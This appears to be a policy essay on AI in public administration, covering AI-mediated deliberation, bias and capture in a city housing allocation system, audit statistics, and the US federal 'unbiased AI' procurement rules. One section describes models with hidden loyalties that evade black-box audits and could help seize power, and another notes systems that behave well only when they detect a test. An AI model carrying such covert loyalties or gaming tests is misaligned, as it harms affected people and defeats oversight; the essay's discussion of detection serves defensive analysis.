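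Results from groups of five may not hold for a city. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 written opinions about public questions and found that the models' summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. Those models only summarised what people wrote, whereas the Habermas Machine chooses between statements by simulating a vote. A city consulting thousands of residents would have good reason to keep the simulated vote.

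Participants may also differ from the people a system will affect. The chatbot study excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI and could not balance its sample by race. A council that recruited online would miss residents without internet access, who may well be among those who most need housing. Even a perfectly representative sample of the city would consist mainly of people who will never apply for a flat. The council could invite more applicants, but it would then have to decide how much extra weight to give their views.

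Defenders can reply that ordinary politics has the same fault. Tessler and colleagues (2026) note that groups with more time, knowledge and coordination can dominate traditional consultations. An online process that takes an hour is easier for a single mother to join than three weekends in a conference centre.

*Habermolt* (2026) would make public deliberation easier still by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. But *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of models reached nearly complete agreement where human groups had not. The task was a logic puzzle, so the models might behave differently when deliberating about housing. If they overstated agreement there too, the council would see a consensus that its residents had never reached.

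### Whether the mediator steers the result

Whoever drafts a group's statement can influence what the group agrees to. Tessler and colleagues tested whether participants' views moved in the direction the machine's statements leaned, and found no significant link. This is some evidence against a crude slant, but the test would not detect a mediator that left an unwelcome option out of every draft.

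*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) raises a different worry, that a language model may just be good at finding wording acceptable to people who still disagree. It suggests testing whether participants have integrated one another's perspectives, as well as whether they approve of the text. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the theorist Volpe argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. If so, a system trained to maximise endorsement may cut short the arguments that people most need to have.

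Human mediators also steer discussions, and nobody can rerun a meeting with a different chair. But a council could run the same opinions through AI systems from several suppliers, publish the rule for choosing between drafts, and let residents put their own wording to the vote. The rule needs public scrutiny because it contains a political choice. For example, an earlier version of the Habermas Machine could be set to weigh everyone's preferences equally or to consider only the most dissatisfied person.

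### From agreement to authority

Even if the council solved all these problems and a representative group of residents agreed on a clear goal, their agreement would not entitle the housing authority to act on it. The participants answered a question about goals without being asked to grant power over their neighbours, and the other residents never had a vote.

The best reply is that institutions that already have the authority to decide can use such agreement as evidence. Defenders of public reason could use it to check their guesses about what citizens can accept, and an elected council could adopt the shared goal and answer for it at the next election. Abiri's proposed public constitution for AI would go further by letting all voters ratify the text.

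### How much agreement survives a hard choice

No study seems to have measured how well agreement on general aims predicts agreement on specific trade-offs. Existing results suggest that agreement is much lower on trade-offs. Participants in the chatbot study agreed by wide margins on general principles, while the AI's rule in Koster's game beat its strongest rival by only 54.5 to 45.5. But the two studies used different participants and different questions, so comparing their results cannot show how large the drop is.

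Agreement on principles may also be shallow. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. It proposes testing whether people's principles predict their judgments by forcing them to make trade-offs.

People can make such trade-offs when they have time. In 2019, two citizens' juries in England, of 18 people each, weighed the accuracy of AI systems against their ability to explain their decisions. Jurors generally favoured accuracy in medicine, but gave explanation at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. A general principle that AI should be "accurate and transparent" would have hidden this difference. The juries' conclusions informed the data protection regulator but did not bind it.

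The council could run the missing study itself. It would recruit a random sample of residents and an extra sample of housing applicants, and ask whether they agree that the city should house as many people in need as it can. It would then show those who agreed two plans for the 120-room building. One houses 144 people in 84 households, and the other houses 156 people in 66 households. Some participants would choose at once, some after deliberating, and some behind a veil of ignorance.

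The most useful result would be how often two people who endorsed the goal also chose the same plan. If they split 55 to 45, two people picked at random would match 50.5 percent of the time, barely above chance. If they split 90 to 10, the figure would be 82 percent. A high figure in every group, including the applicants, would be good evidence of a shared goal specific enough to help set the weight. If the figure stayed near 50 percent even after deliberation, the council would have to choose between the plans itself and defend its choice to the residents who wanted the other one.

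## Could a system favour one group without anyone noticing?

Suppose the council consults its residents, then chooses a weight and publishes it. People who opposed that weight can still try to have it changed inside the housing system, where changing a setting takes no vote and few people will look. A developers' lobby, a church or a governing party might want such a change. An engineer might also make one by accident. The refused families would get the same letter whether the change was deliberate or accidental.

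A city should respond differently to error, prejudice and capture. An error is a mistake that nobody would defend once they understood it, such as a program that reads a missing payslip as a high income. Prejudice means treating a group worse because of an unjustified belief about it, whether an official wrote the belief into a rule or the system learned it from past decisions. Capture happens when someone bends the system to serve their own sectional interest. If the city mistakes capture for an error, it will correct the formula but leave in place the people who bent it.

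### Where an interest can enter

An interest can enter a system at six points, and different people control each of them.

| Where it enters | Who usually controls it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of proxy | Managers and engineers who define the target | Design documents, and the formula if there is one |
| Training data | Officials who decided past cases, and engineers who select the records | Old files and the list of records used, if the agency keeps them |
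| Threshold | Anyone who may edit one number | A log of changes, if someone switched it on |
| Supplier's instructions | The supplier's staff | The text of the instructions, which the supplier may keep confidential |
| Later updates | The supplier | A version number, and release notes that may omit the change |
| Hidden loyalty | An insider or intruder with access to the model's training | Training and access records at the developer, perhaps nothing at the agency |

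A lobby would probably prefer to influence the proxy, because it can do so openly and sound technical. Developers could propose measuring "neighbourhood stability" by how long a household has lived at its present address. This reasonable-sounding measure would push recent migrants and women who have just left a violent partner down the list.

A proxy can also disadvantage a group that nobody meant to single out. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, looked for students misusing a grant for living away from home. It scored them by type of education, age and the distance between addresses. It did not use origin, but Computable reports that students with a non-European migration background scored higher and so faced more checks. The Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria and concluded that DUO had indirectly discriminated.

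Officials influence a system trained on cases they decided, even if they retired years ago. The Dutch tax authority kept a register of suspected and proven fraud that covered at least 244,273 people, and consulted it when building risk models. An official's suspicion about one person could therefore affect how the authority later treated others. Interest groups can also supply training data that favours them. A landlords' association, for example, might offer the housing authority a database of "problem tenants" that includes everyone who has complained about damp.

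A threshold can be set to disadvantage one group and still look neutral, because it is the same for everyone. Suppose 400 applicants from one faith score between 0.55 and 0.57, along with 50 other applicants. Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.57 would refuse eight times as many additional people from that faith as from the rest of the city. Someone who had seen the scores could choose 0.57 for this reason and defend it as a way to save money.

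The supplier of a language model can add standing instructions that apply to every case. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the change was crude, but an instruction to be stricter about missing documents in certain postcodes would be much harder to notice.

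Contracts can keep outsiders from learning what a supplier has done. When researchers studying Denmark's welfare system asked the company NNIT about its work on fraud-control algorithms, it cited confidentiality and gave no further information about its contracts, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Updates make oversight harder still, because a city that has carefully examined one version may be using another a month later.

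### Loyalties hidden in a model

Someone could also make a system favour one group deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their stated purpose while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group. They worry mainly that leaders or company insiders might use such systems to seize power, especially once armed forces rely on AI. They also warn that a disloyal system could pass its loyalty on to later systems if developers used it to help build them.

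An agency would find such a loyalty hard to detect, because the model could behave normally in almost every case the agency examined. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) built test models with narrow loyalties and tried five detection methods that use only a model's outputs, but the loyalties evaded detection. Records of who had access to the training and what they changed may be more informative than any number of test questions.

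A housing authority is an unlikely target for anyone planning to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system. A lobby can instead argue for a proxy that favours its group, which is cheaper, needs no accomplice at an AI company and may be legal. Hidden loyalties are a more serious danger in the police or the army. The city could still end up with one if its supplier built the housing product on a model that someone had tampered with for another purpose.

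### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch benefits office used a self-learning model to pick out applications that might contain mistakes. The model used dozens of indicators, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision by the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to fine the finance minister. From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether an applicant for childcare benefit had Dutch nationality, which officials had added because of what they found in earlier inspections. Officials were more likely to check a claim by hand if the applicant did not have Dutch nationality and also matched other indicators.

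The minister accepted that nobody had properly justified the indicator. The authority found it discriminatory and imposed fines totalling €2.75 million for its use, for using nationality data to search for organised fraud, and for storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which the office did not need. In May 2018, the office's records still listed more than 1.4 million people with dual nationality, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

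The use of nationality came to light when a childminder agency in Eindhoven noticed in late 2016 that a tax official had listed parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, according to NL Times' *Investigation launched into ethnic profiling at Dutch Tax Authority*. The data protection authority received a tip in April 2017, but the benefits office kept nationality as an indicator in its model for about another 18 months.

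About 69,000 people applied for redress over the wider affair. By February 2026, the government had recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims and awarded each at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). The number of real victims is now disputed. Seven sources told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

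Neither figure measures how much harm the nationality indicator did. The model only chose whose claims officials would check, and the affair also included wrongful demands for repayment and the officials' own fraud inquiries. The indicator is still a clear case of prejudice, because officials gave the model an unjustified generalisation about foreigners. Nobody seems to have gained from it, so it does not look like capture.

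### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler method. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026) explains that the government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared it with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden income while claiming benefits. If a person could not explain the discrepancy, the government decided that they owed a debt.

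The court records that between about July 2015 and November 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The method was wrong in both arithmetic and law, and the student's case shows how it could harm people with irregular work, but nothing suggests that anyone chose it for that reason.

Officials then helped keep the error going. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* that two people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled another department in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission made no such finding against four others. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*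 identifies one of them as Scott Morrison, the minister at the time.

The corruption findings on Robodebt are about deceiving other officials, and do not show that anyone tilted the scheme towards a favoured group. Some people will still call it capture by a government that wanted to show savings, but most taxpayers share the aim of saving public money. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the government had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion, and puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion.

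### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid this kind of scandal when it built Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications needed investigation. None of the model's 15 features explicitly recorded gender or race. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examined the model with the city's cooperation. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The model had learned from past investigations, and the city admitted that the staff who labelled those cases had relied on subjective judgment.

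The city tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022, and the results did not affect the applicants. Whether the model was unfair, and to which group, depended on how fairness was measured.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
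| Wrongly flagged, out of those it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but on the last the model was wrong more often about Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly between the groups. Lighthouse Reports points out that when the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, narrowing the gap on one measure will widen it on another.

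The engineers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved it. This almost closed the gap between the two groups on the city's measure. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the change widened that gap.

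When the city used the adjusted model on real applications from June to August 2023, the bias changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than staff at choosing whom to investigate. The city shelved it in November 2023.

This bias was an error, perhaps partly caused by old prejudice in the labels. A bias that changes direction between trials is hard to attribute to an interest group. The city caught it because it had decided in advance which groups to compare and kept measuring after launch. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

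### What tests of language models have found

A language model that reads applications could favour one group even if nobody had chosen a proxy or a threshold. Some English councils already use language models to summarise notes about people who need care. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) compared language models' summaries of male and female versions of the records of 617 older people from a London council. Google's Gemma tended to play down women's needs and described men's health problems more directly. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference between the sexes.

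The records came from a real public service, so the test is close to what an AI authority would do. But it measured the wording of summaries, not who received care. A system that ranked people from the summaries could not ignore the difference in tone the way a social worker who knows the client might.

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models job descriptions from 70 professions, each with two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. He asked the models to choose between them, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the CV with the woman's name about 57 percent of the time, and all 22 favoured women. When they scored each CV separately, the difference between men and women was negligible.

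A forced choice between two similar candidates can exaggerate a tiny preference. A housing authority has to make this kind of choice when it fills its last few flats, so the exaggerated figure may be the relevant one there.

Tests of political leaning are more common but less useful to an agency. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and Republicans and Democrats often agreed. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

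This measures what readers perceive, and an answer can seem slanted because it is accurate. Questionnaires that ask a model to agree or disagree with political statements have a different weakness. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models gave substantially different answers when they no longer had to pick from a fixed list. A model that sounds left-wing about taxes may still treat left-wing and right-wing tenants identically. The city would learn more by testing the model on the city's own housing files. It would need to repeat the test with current models, since these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

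### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the system approves half the applicants from most groups but only 49 percent from one of them. An auditor who compares that group with another of equal need has to distinguish the gap from chance. The number of cases she needs from each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 means she accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap, in either direction, when there is none. The 0.84 gives her an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of this size if one exists. With approval rates of 50 and 49 percent, she needs about 39,200 cases per group. If the lower rate were 45 percent, she would need only about 1,560 per group, and if it were 49.5 percent, about 157,000.

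If a group's approval rate falls by even one percentage point, from 50 to 49 percent, the system refuses 10,000 more people in a million decisions on that group. None of them can tell that the fall is why they were refused, because the system refuses 510,000 people from the group, and each has about a 2 percent chance of being one of the additional 10,000.

A national agency that makes a million such decisions has plenty of cases to analyse, but a city does not. Suppose the housing authority decides 50,000 applications a year and members of one faith make 2,500 of them. Comparing them with everyone else reduces the number of cases needed from that faith to about 20,600, but collecting them would still take more than eight years. The supplier would have updated the system many times by then, so the auditor would be averaging over several different systems.

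The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows which groups to compare. If she tests only the groups named in discrimination law, she will miss a bias against, for example, people who have moved house three times in five years. But if she tests 20 groups at the 5 percent level, she can expect about one false alarm even when the system is fair.

### When the tilt is in the goal

More cases do not help if the bias is built into the system's target. Suppose two communities each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 urgently need a home. In one community, families in trouble go to an emergency shelter. In the other, relatives often take them in, so only 300 of the 500 ever spend a night in a shelter.

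A system that perfectly identifies families with shelter nights will approve 500 families from the first community and 300 from the second. An auditor who checks its decisions against the shelter records will find no mistakes in either community, because the 200 families staying on their relatives' sofas will count as correct refusals. She will see that approval rates differ, but the authority can cite the same records as evidence that the second community has less need.

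The council's weights raise the same problem, because an auditor could certify the allocation at either 0.59 or 0.61 as faithful to the official goal.

To find this kind of bias, someone has to judge need without using the authority's own definition. The council could send caseworkers to visit a random sample of refused households and compare what they find with the system's scores. Visiting 300 from each of the two communities would easily show whether urgent need was much more common among refused families in one than in the other. The caseworkers would apply their own ideas of need, so the council would still have to debate the result.

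### What each remedy can detect

Publishing goals and weights is the best protection against a biased goal or proxy, because anyone can then object before it harms people. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) argues that Rotterdam could have identified the bias in its welfare model before using it, by examining the categories built into the model and comparing them with the history of the Dutch welfare system. A tenants' group could similarly see, without running a test, that "years at present address" will hurt migrants.

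But a published design does not show how a system behaves. The City of Amsterdam's entry in the national register of algorithms disclosed that Smart Check used 15 data points and learned from historical data, and described the city's bias analysis. The entry could not have shown that the bias would later change direction. Publication reveals even less about a language model, because the model's instructions do not show its weights, and it reveals nothing about a hidden loyalty.

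Paired test cases show directly whether a particular trait changes a decision. An auditor submits the same file twice, changing only one trait, such as the applicant's religion. This needs far fewer cases than comparing groups, because the two files are otherwise identical. If the trait turns one approval in a hundred into a refusal and never does the reverse, about 800 pairs give her the same 80 percent chance of detecting it. But a language model may also change its answer at random, which makes the effect harder to detect. If 5 percent of pairs go against the group and 4 percent go in its favour, the net effect is still one in a hundred, but she needs about 7,100 pairs.

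These tests don't show the effect of any detail the auditor leaves unchanged. If she changes the stated religion but not the children's school, the system may still infer the religion from the school's name. If she also changes the school, she may change the distance to it, which the authority is entitled to consider. A system can also behave well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did in emissions checks. The city should keep some test files secret and mix them with real applications. It should also rerun the same files after every update, which is the easiest way to notice that a new version treats someone differently.

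In an independent re-run, an outside body feeds stored applications into the same version of the system and checks whether the decisions match the originals. This can reveal an undocumented setting, or a manager who changed results afterwards to help a friend, but not a bias that was present in both runs.

Re-runs also depend on better records than many agencies keep. Lighthouse Reports could not legally see individual applicants' data, so it designed tests and Amsterdam ran them. The city failed to reproduce exactly its original split between training and test data, and some results differed from its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, but an outsider who cannot see the data has to trust the body it is investigating.

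A city can give the same applications to systems from several suppliers and have people review the cases where the systems disagree. This could expose a bias that one supplier introduced, including a hidden loyalty, if it showed up in those cases. But suppliers train on similar data and sometimes build on the same underlying model, so their systems may share a bias. Rozado's 22 models all preferred the woman, so an employer who compared them would have seen no sign of a problem. The systems will also share a bias if the city gives every supplier the same biased goal.

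Appeals can correct mistakes that a person can recognise in her own case, such as a wrong income figure or a child left off the record. They are poor at revealing a small bias, because each of the 10,000 people who lose out receives a refusal that looks ordinary. People who appeal also tend to have more time and confidence than those who give up, so the cases that reach a panel may not be typical of all refusals.

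Successful appeals may change nothing for other people. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt, and the government had legal advice that it was unlawful. The Federal Court notes that the government continued anyway. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, while letters went out to thousands of others. The full story emerged only through a royal commission, which heard 115 witnesses over 46 days, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). A rule that suspended a method after, say, five similar successful appeals would have made it much harder for the government to continue.

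A city that can't fund all of these remedies should publish its goals, rerun its test files after each update, and visit a sample of refused households. None of these would reliably find a hidden loyalty, but together they cover the easier ways of serving an interest, which a lobby is more likely to use.

### Catching biased officials

Bias in a single official is harder to measure than bias in a system. Suppose an official decides 500 applications a year, half from each of two groups. An auditor could reliably detect a gap in her approval rates only if it reached about 12 percentage points. The auditor also cannot give her the same file twice under different names, because she would notice.

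Researchers test for bias by sending matched requests to many officials. Einstein and Glick (2017), in *Does Race Affect Access to Government Services?*, emailed American public housing officials under names that suggested white, Black or Hispanic applicants. The officials replied to Black and white applicants at equal rates, but were 20 percentage points less likely to greet Hispanic applicants by name. This is good evidence of how officials as a group answered emails, but it doesn't show whom they housed or which of them were biased.

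Comparing an automated system with the staff it would replace can also expose bias in the staff. When Amsterdam compared Smart Check with its existing process, it found that staff wrongly investigated women more often than men. They also seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones, while the first version of the model did the opposite. An agency could run the same comparison to check whether its staff were fair, without automating anything.

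A prejudiced official's colleagues may hear a remark about foreigners or notice a suspicious spreadsheet, but a biased setting in an AI system can affect decisions without anyone in the office expressing prejudice.

Deliberate favouritism through software leaves different evidence from favouritism by an official. If a developer bribes a housing official, investigators can look for payments, messages and a pattern in the files she handled. If the developer instead persuades the software supplier to change a setting, the evidence will be in the supplier's emails, access logs and old versions of the software. Unless the city's contract obliges the supplier to keep these records and hand them over, investigators may have nothing to examine.

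## Can a government define neutrality without taking a side?

An auditor can look for bias in a housing system only once someone has decided what an unbiased system would do. In the United States, the president and his budget office have tried to define this for the AI that federal agencies buy. Their rule mostly concerns chatbots' answers, so it affects few binding decisions. But it is an example of an elected government trying to define neutrality when its opponents disagree about what neutrality means.

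### The order and the memorandum

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows agencies to buy only large language models that developers have built according to two principles:

1. Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
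2. Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

That exception gives suppliers more room than the order's title suggests. The budget office must let them be open about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or test results, so the neutrality principle works partly as a disclosure rule.

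Budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask every supplier for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about the model's instructions and content filters, the supplier's bias tests, any training outside the United States, and any changes the supplier made to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies should avoid demanding the learned numbers inside the model, which suppliers guard as trade secrets.

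The requirements applied to new purchases immediately, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. National security systems and AI that a contractor uses for its own administration are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles to national security systems too. Agencies that download a free open-source model only have to check it before use. If a supplier refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract and, under the order, charge the supplier for removing the model. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

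### What agencies have done with it

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, first proposed strict terms and then loosened them. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to ensure that their systems did not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements (ExecutiveGov, *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*). A revised draft in June drew more than 75 comments. One coalition of contractors replied that firms running someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

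GSA's final clause, which took effect on 19 October, drops the ban on ideological judgements and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. But the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that ideological content could mean very different things to different people. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, welcomed the cuts because she considers the neutrality requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Both spoke to FedScoop for *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

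The Pentagon moved the other way, giving its buyers template language for enforcing both principles and reminding them in a memo dated 20 October that compliance is mandatory (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Buyers may adapt the templates, and Lyskawa (2026) warns in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that officials could apply the broad wording unevenly.

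There seems to be no public report of an agency refusing or ending a contract because a model broke the neutrality principle. The nearest case was mainly about limits on how the government could use a model, rather than slanted answers. Early in 2026, Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and the defence secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Litigation continues in another court.

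Critics of the rule have also tried to use it. In February 2026, more than 30 advocacy groups asked the budget office to remove xAI's Grok from federal agencies, arguing that its record of racist and false output was inconsistent with the order. FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI's Grok* quotes their letter. By October, the health department, the Treasury and the federal personnel office were using Grok to some degree, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Officials may have examined the complaint and rejected it, or ignored it. The groups cannot use the order to find out which, because it gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court.

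### The government's case

In the order, Trump claims that Americans of all ages will rely on AI to learn and to run their daily lives, and that ideological agendas built into models distort what people learn. He argues that the government should hesitate to regulate the models private customers buy, but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. At the signing, he promised that the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality" (Michigan Public, 2025).

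A city that orders a housing system is a customer, and it may say what it wants without telling anyone else what to build. But developers have little reason to maintain a separate model for one customer, so a large buyer's specification can change what everybody gets. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told American Bazaar that leading developers would alter their speech to suit the politics of the moment.

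The order gives three examples of the fault it is meant to remove. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for people of other races. A third gave the answer that nobody should "misgender" another person, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The altered pictures are factual errors and the refusals are unequal treatment, so a rule could forbid both without mentioning any ideology. Nearly everyone would agree with the government that the answer about the apocalypse is absurd, but that mistake is a moral one, and historical accuracy would not correct it.

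### Whether naming DEI takes a side

Critics object that the order singles out one ideology as bias. Its definition of DEI in AI includes suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating on those grounds, but also "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, described DEI as the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

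Some of these concepts are also subjects of research, so the two principles can conflict. Einstein and Glick found that American housing officials were less likely to greet Hispanic applicants by name. If a federal analyst asked a model to explain that finding, a truthful answer might mention unconscious bias alongside other possible causes. On a literal reading of the order, the supplier would have to consider whether mentioning the concept counted as incorporating it.

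Defenders can reply that every rule has to name the faults it targets, and that doing so isn't prejudice. Food inspectors, for example, have to name salmonella. The words "such as" also make DEI an example, and Vought omitted it when he restated the principle, so his version covers ideological dogmas of any kind.

The reply works for faults that an inspector could find on either side of politics. A model would suppress facts about race whether it hid evidence of landlord discrimination to please conservatives or crime figures to please progressives. The reply does not work for the list of concepts, because the order names no concept that mainly conservatives use. A later president could copy the order's structure, replace the list with "Christian nationalism" and "traditional gender roles", and also call the result neutral.

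Vought's wording avoids this problem in theory. But the order remains in force, and an official who applies his version must still decide which beliefs are dogmas.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that any government definition of neutrality would fail. Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality itself favours particular values, such as tolerance and civility. They also think there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderation is a political position too, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. They add that no one could confirm that a system was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. They see technical obstacles too, because people with biases produce and select the training data, and a model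 whose answers vary at random can be balanced on average but slanted in a particular case.

These arguments count against a system that favours no position at all, but much less against neutrality of justification. Fisher and colleagues allow that such neutrality may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. The point about hidden intentions is a problem for the federal rule, which forbids developers to encode ideology "intentionally", because a supplier's test results show an agency how the model behaves but not why the supplier made it that way.

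Fisher and colleagues then propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality in chatbots. The last column of the table below applies each technique to a housing authority.

| Technique | What the system does | Could it help decide who gets a flat? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | No, because an undecided family still has no home |
| Avoidance | Offers related information without answering | No, for the same reason |
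| Reasonable pluralism | Presents every reasonable view | Only in debate beforehand, since one family gets the flat |
| Output transparency | Labels a slanted answer as slanted | Yes, in the decision letter |
| Uniform neutrality | Responds alike whoever the user is and whichever side a topic favours | Yes, for traits that should make no difference |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors the user's own leanings | No, because rival applicants want opposite results |
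| System transparency | Comes with a published account of its overall leanings | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Competes with systems that lean other ways | No, where only one authority allocates homes |

Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques four models used in single answers. They first chose the techniques they wanted for each kind of question, such as a range of views on political opinions and refusal of harmful requests. GPT-4o came closest to these choices. It gave a range of views on 99.3 percent of the political opinion questions, while the Chinese model R1 took a side without saying so on about 21 percent of them. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own, and a check by two people on a small sample found 75 percent agreement.

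Choosing the desired answers also required judgement. Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers on rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not meet their standard when it gave several views on 69 percent of those questions. Most liberals would agree with the researchers, but a government that does not accept the Declaration would grade the same answers differently. All four models are now well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to the systems an agency would buy today.

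### Asking people, or asking another model

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a definition of neutrality that leaves the judgement to ordinary people from each side of a dispute. Under this definition, which he calls maximum equal approval, the neutral answer to a divisive question is the one that the opposing sides approve of at equal rates, with that rate as high as possible.

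Suppose a city wants a neutral explanation of rent control and has three drafts. The first is approved by 50 percent of supporters and 50 percent of opponents, the second by 70 percent of each, and the third by 85 percent of supporters and 75 percent of opponents. Under a strict reading of the definition, the city should choose the second, which has the higher approval of the two drafts that both sides approve of equally, even though the third is more popular with both sides. The city could allow a small gap between the two sides' approval rates, but someone would have to choose its size. Someone must also decide who counts as a side. The drafts that tenants and landlords approve of would differ from those that Democrats and Republicans approve of, and a small religious group might not count as a side.

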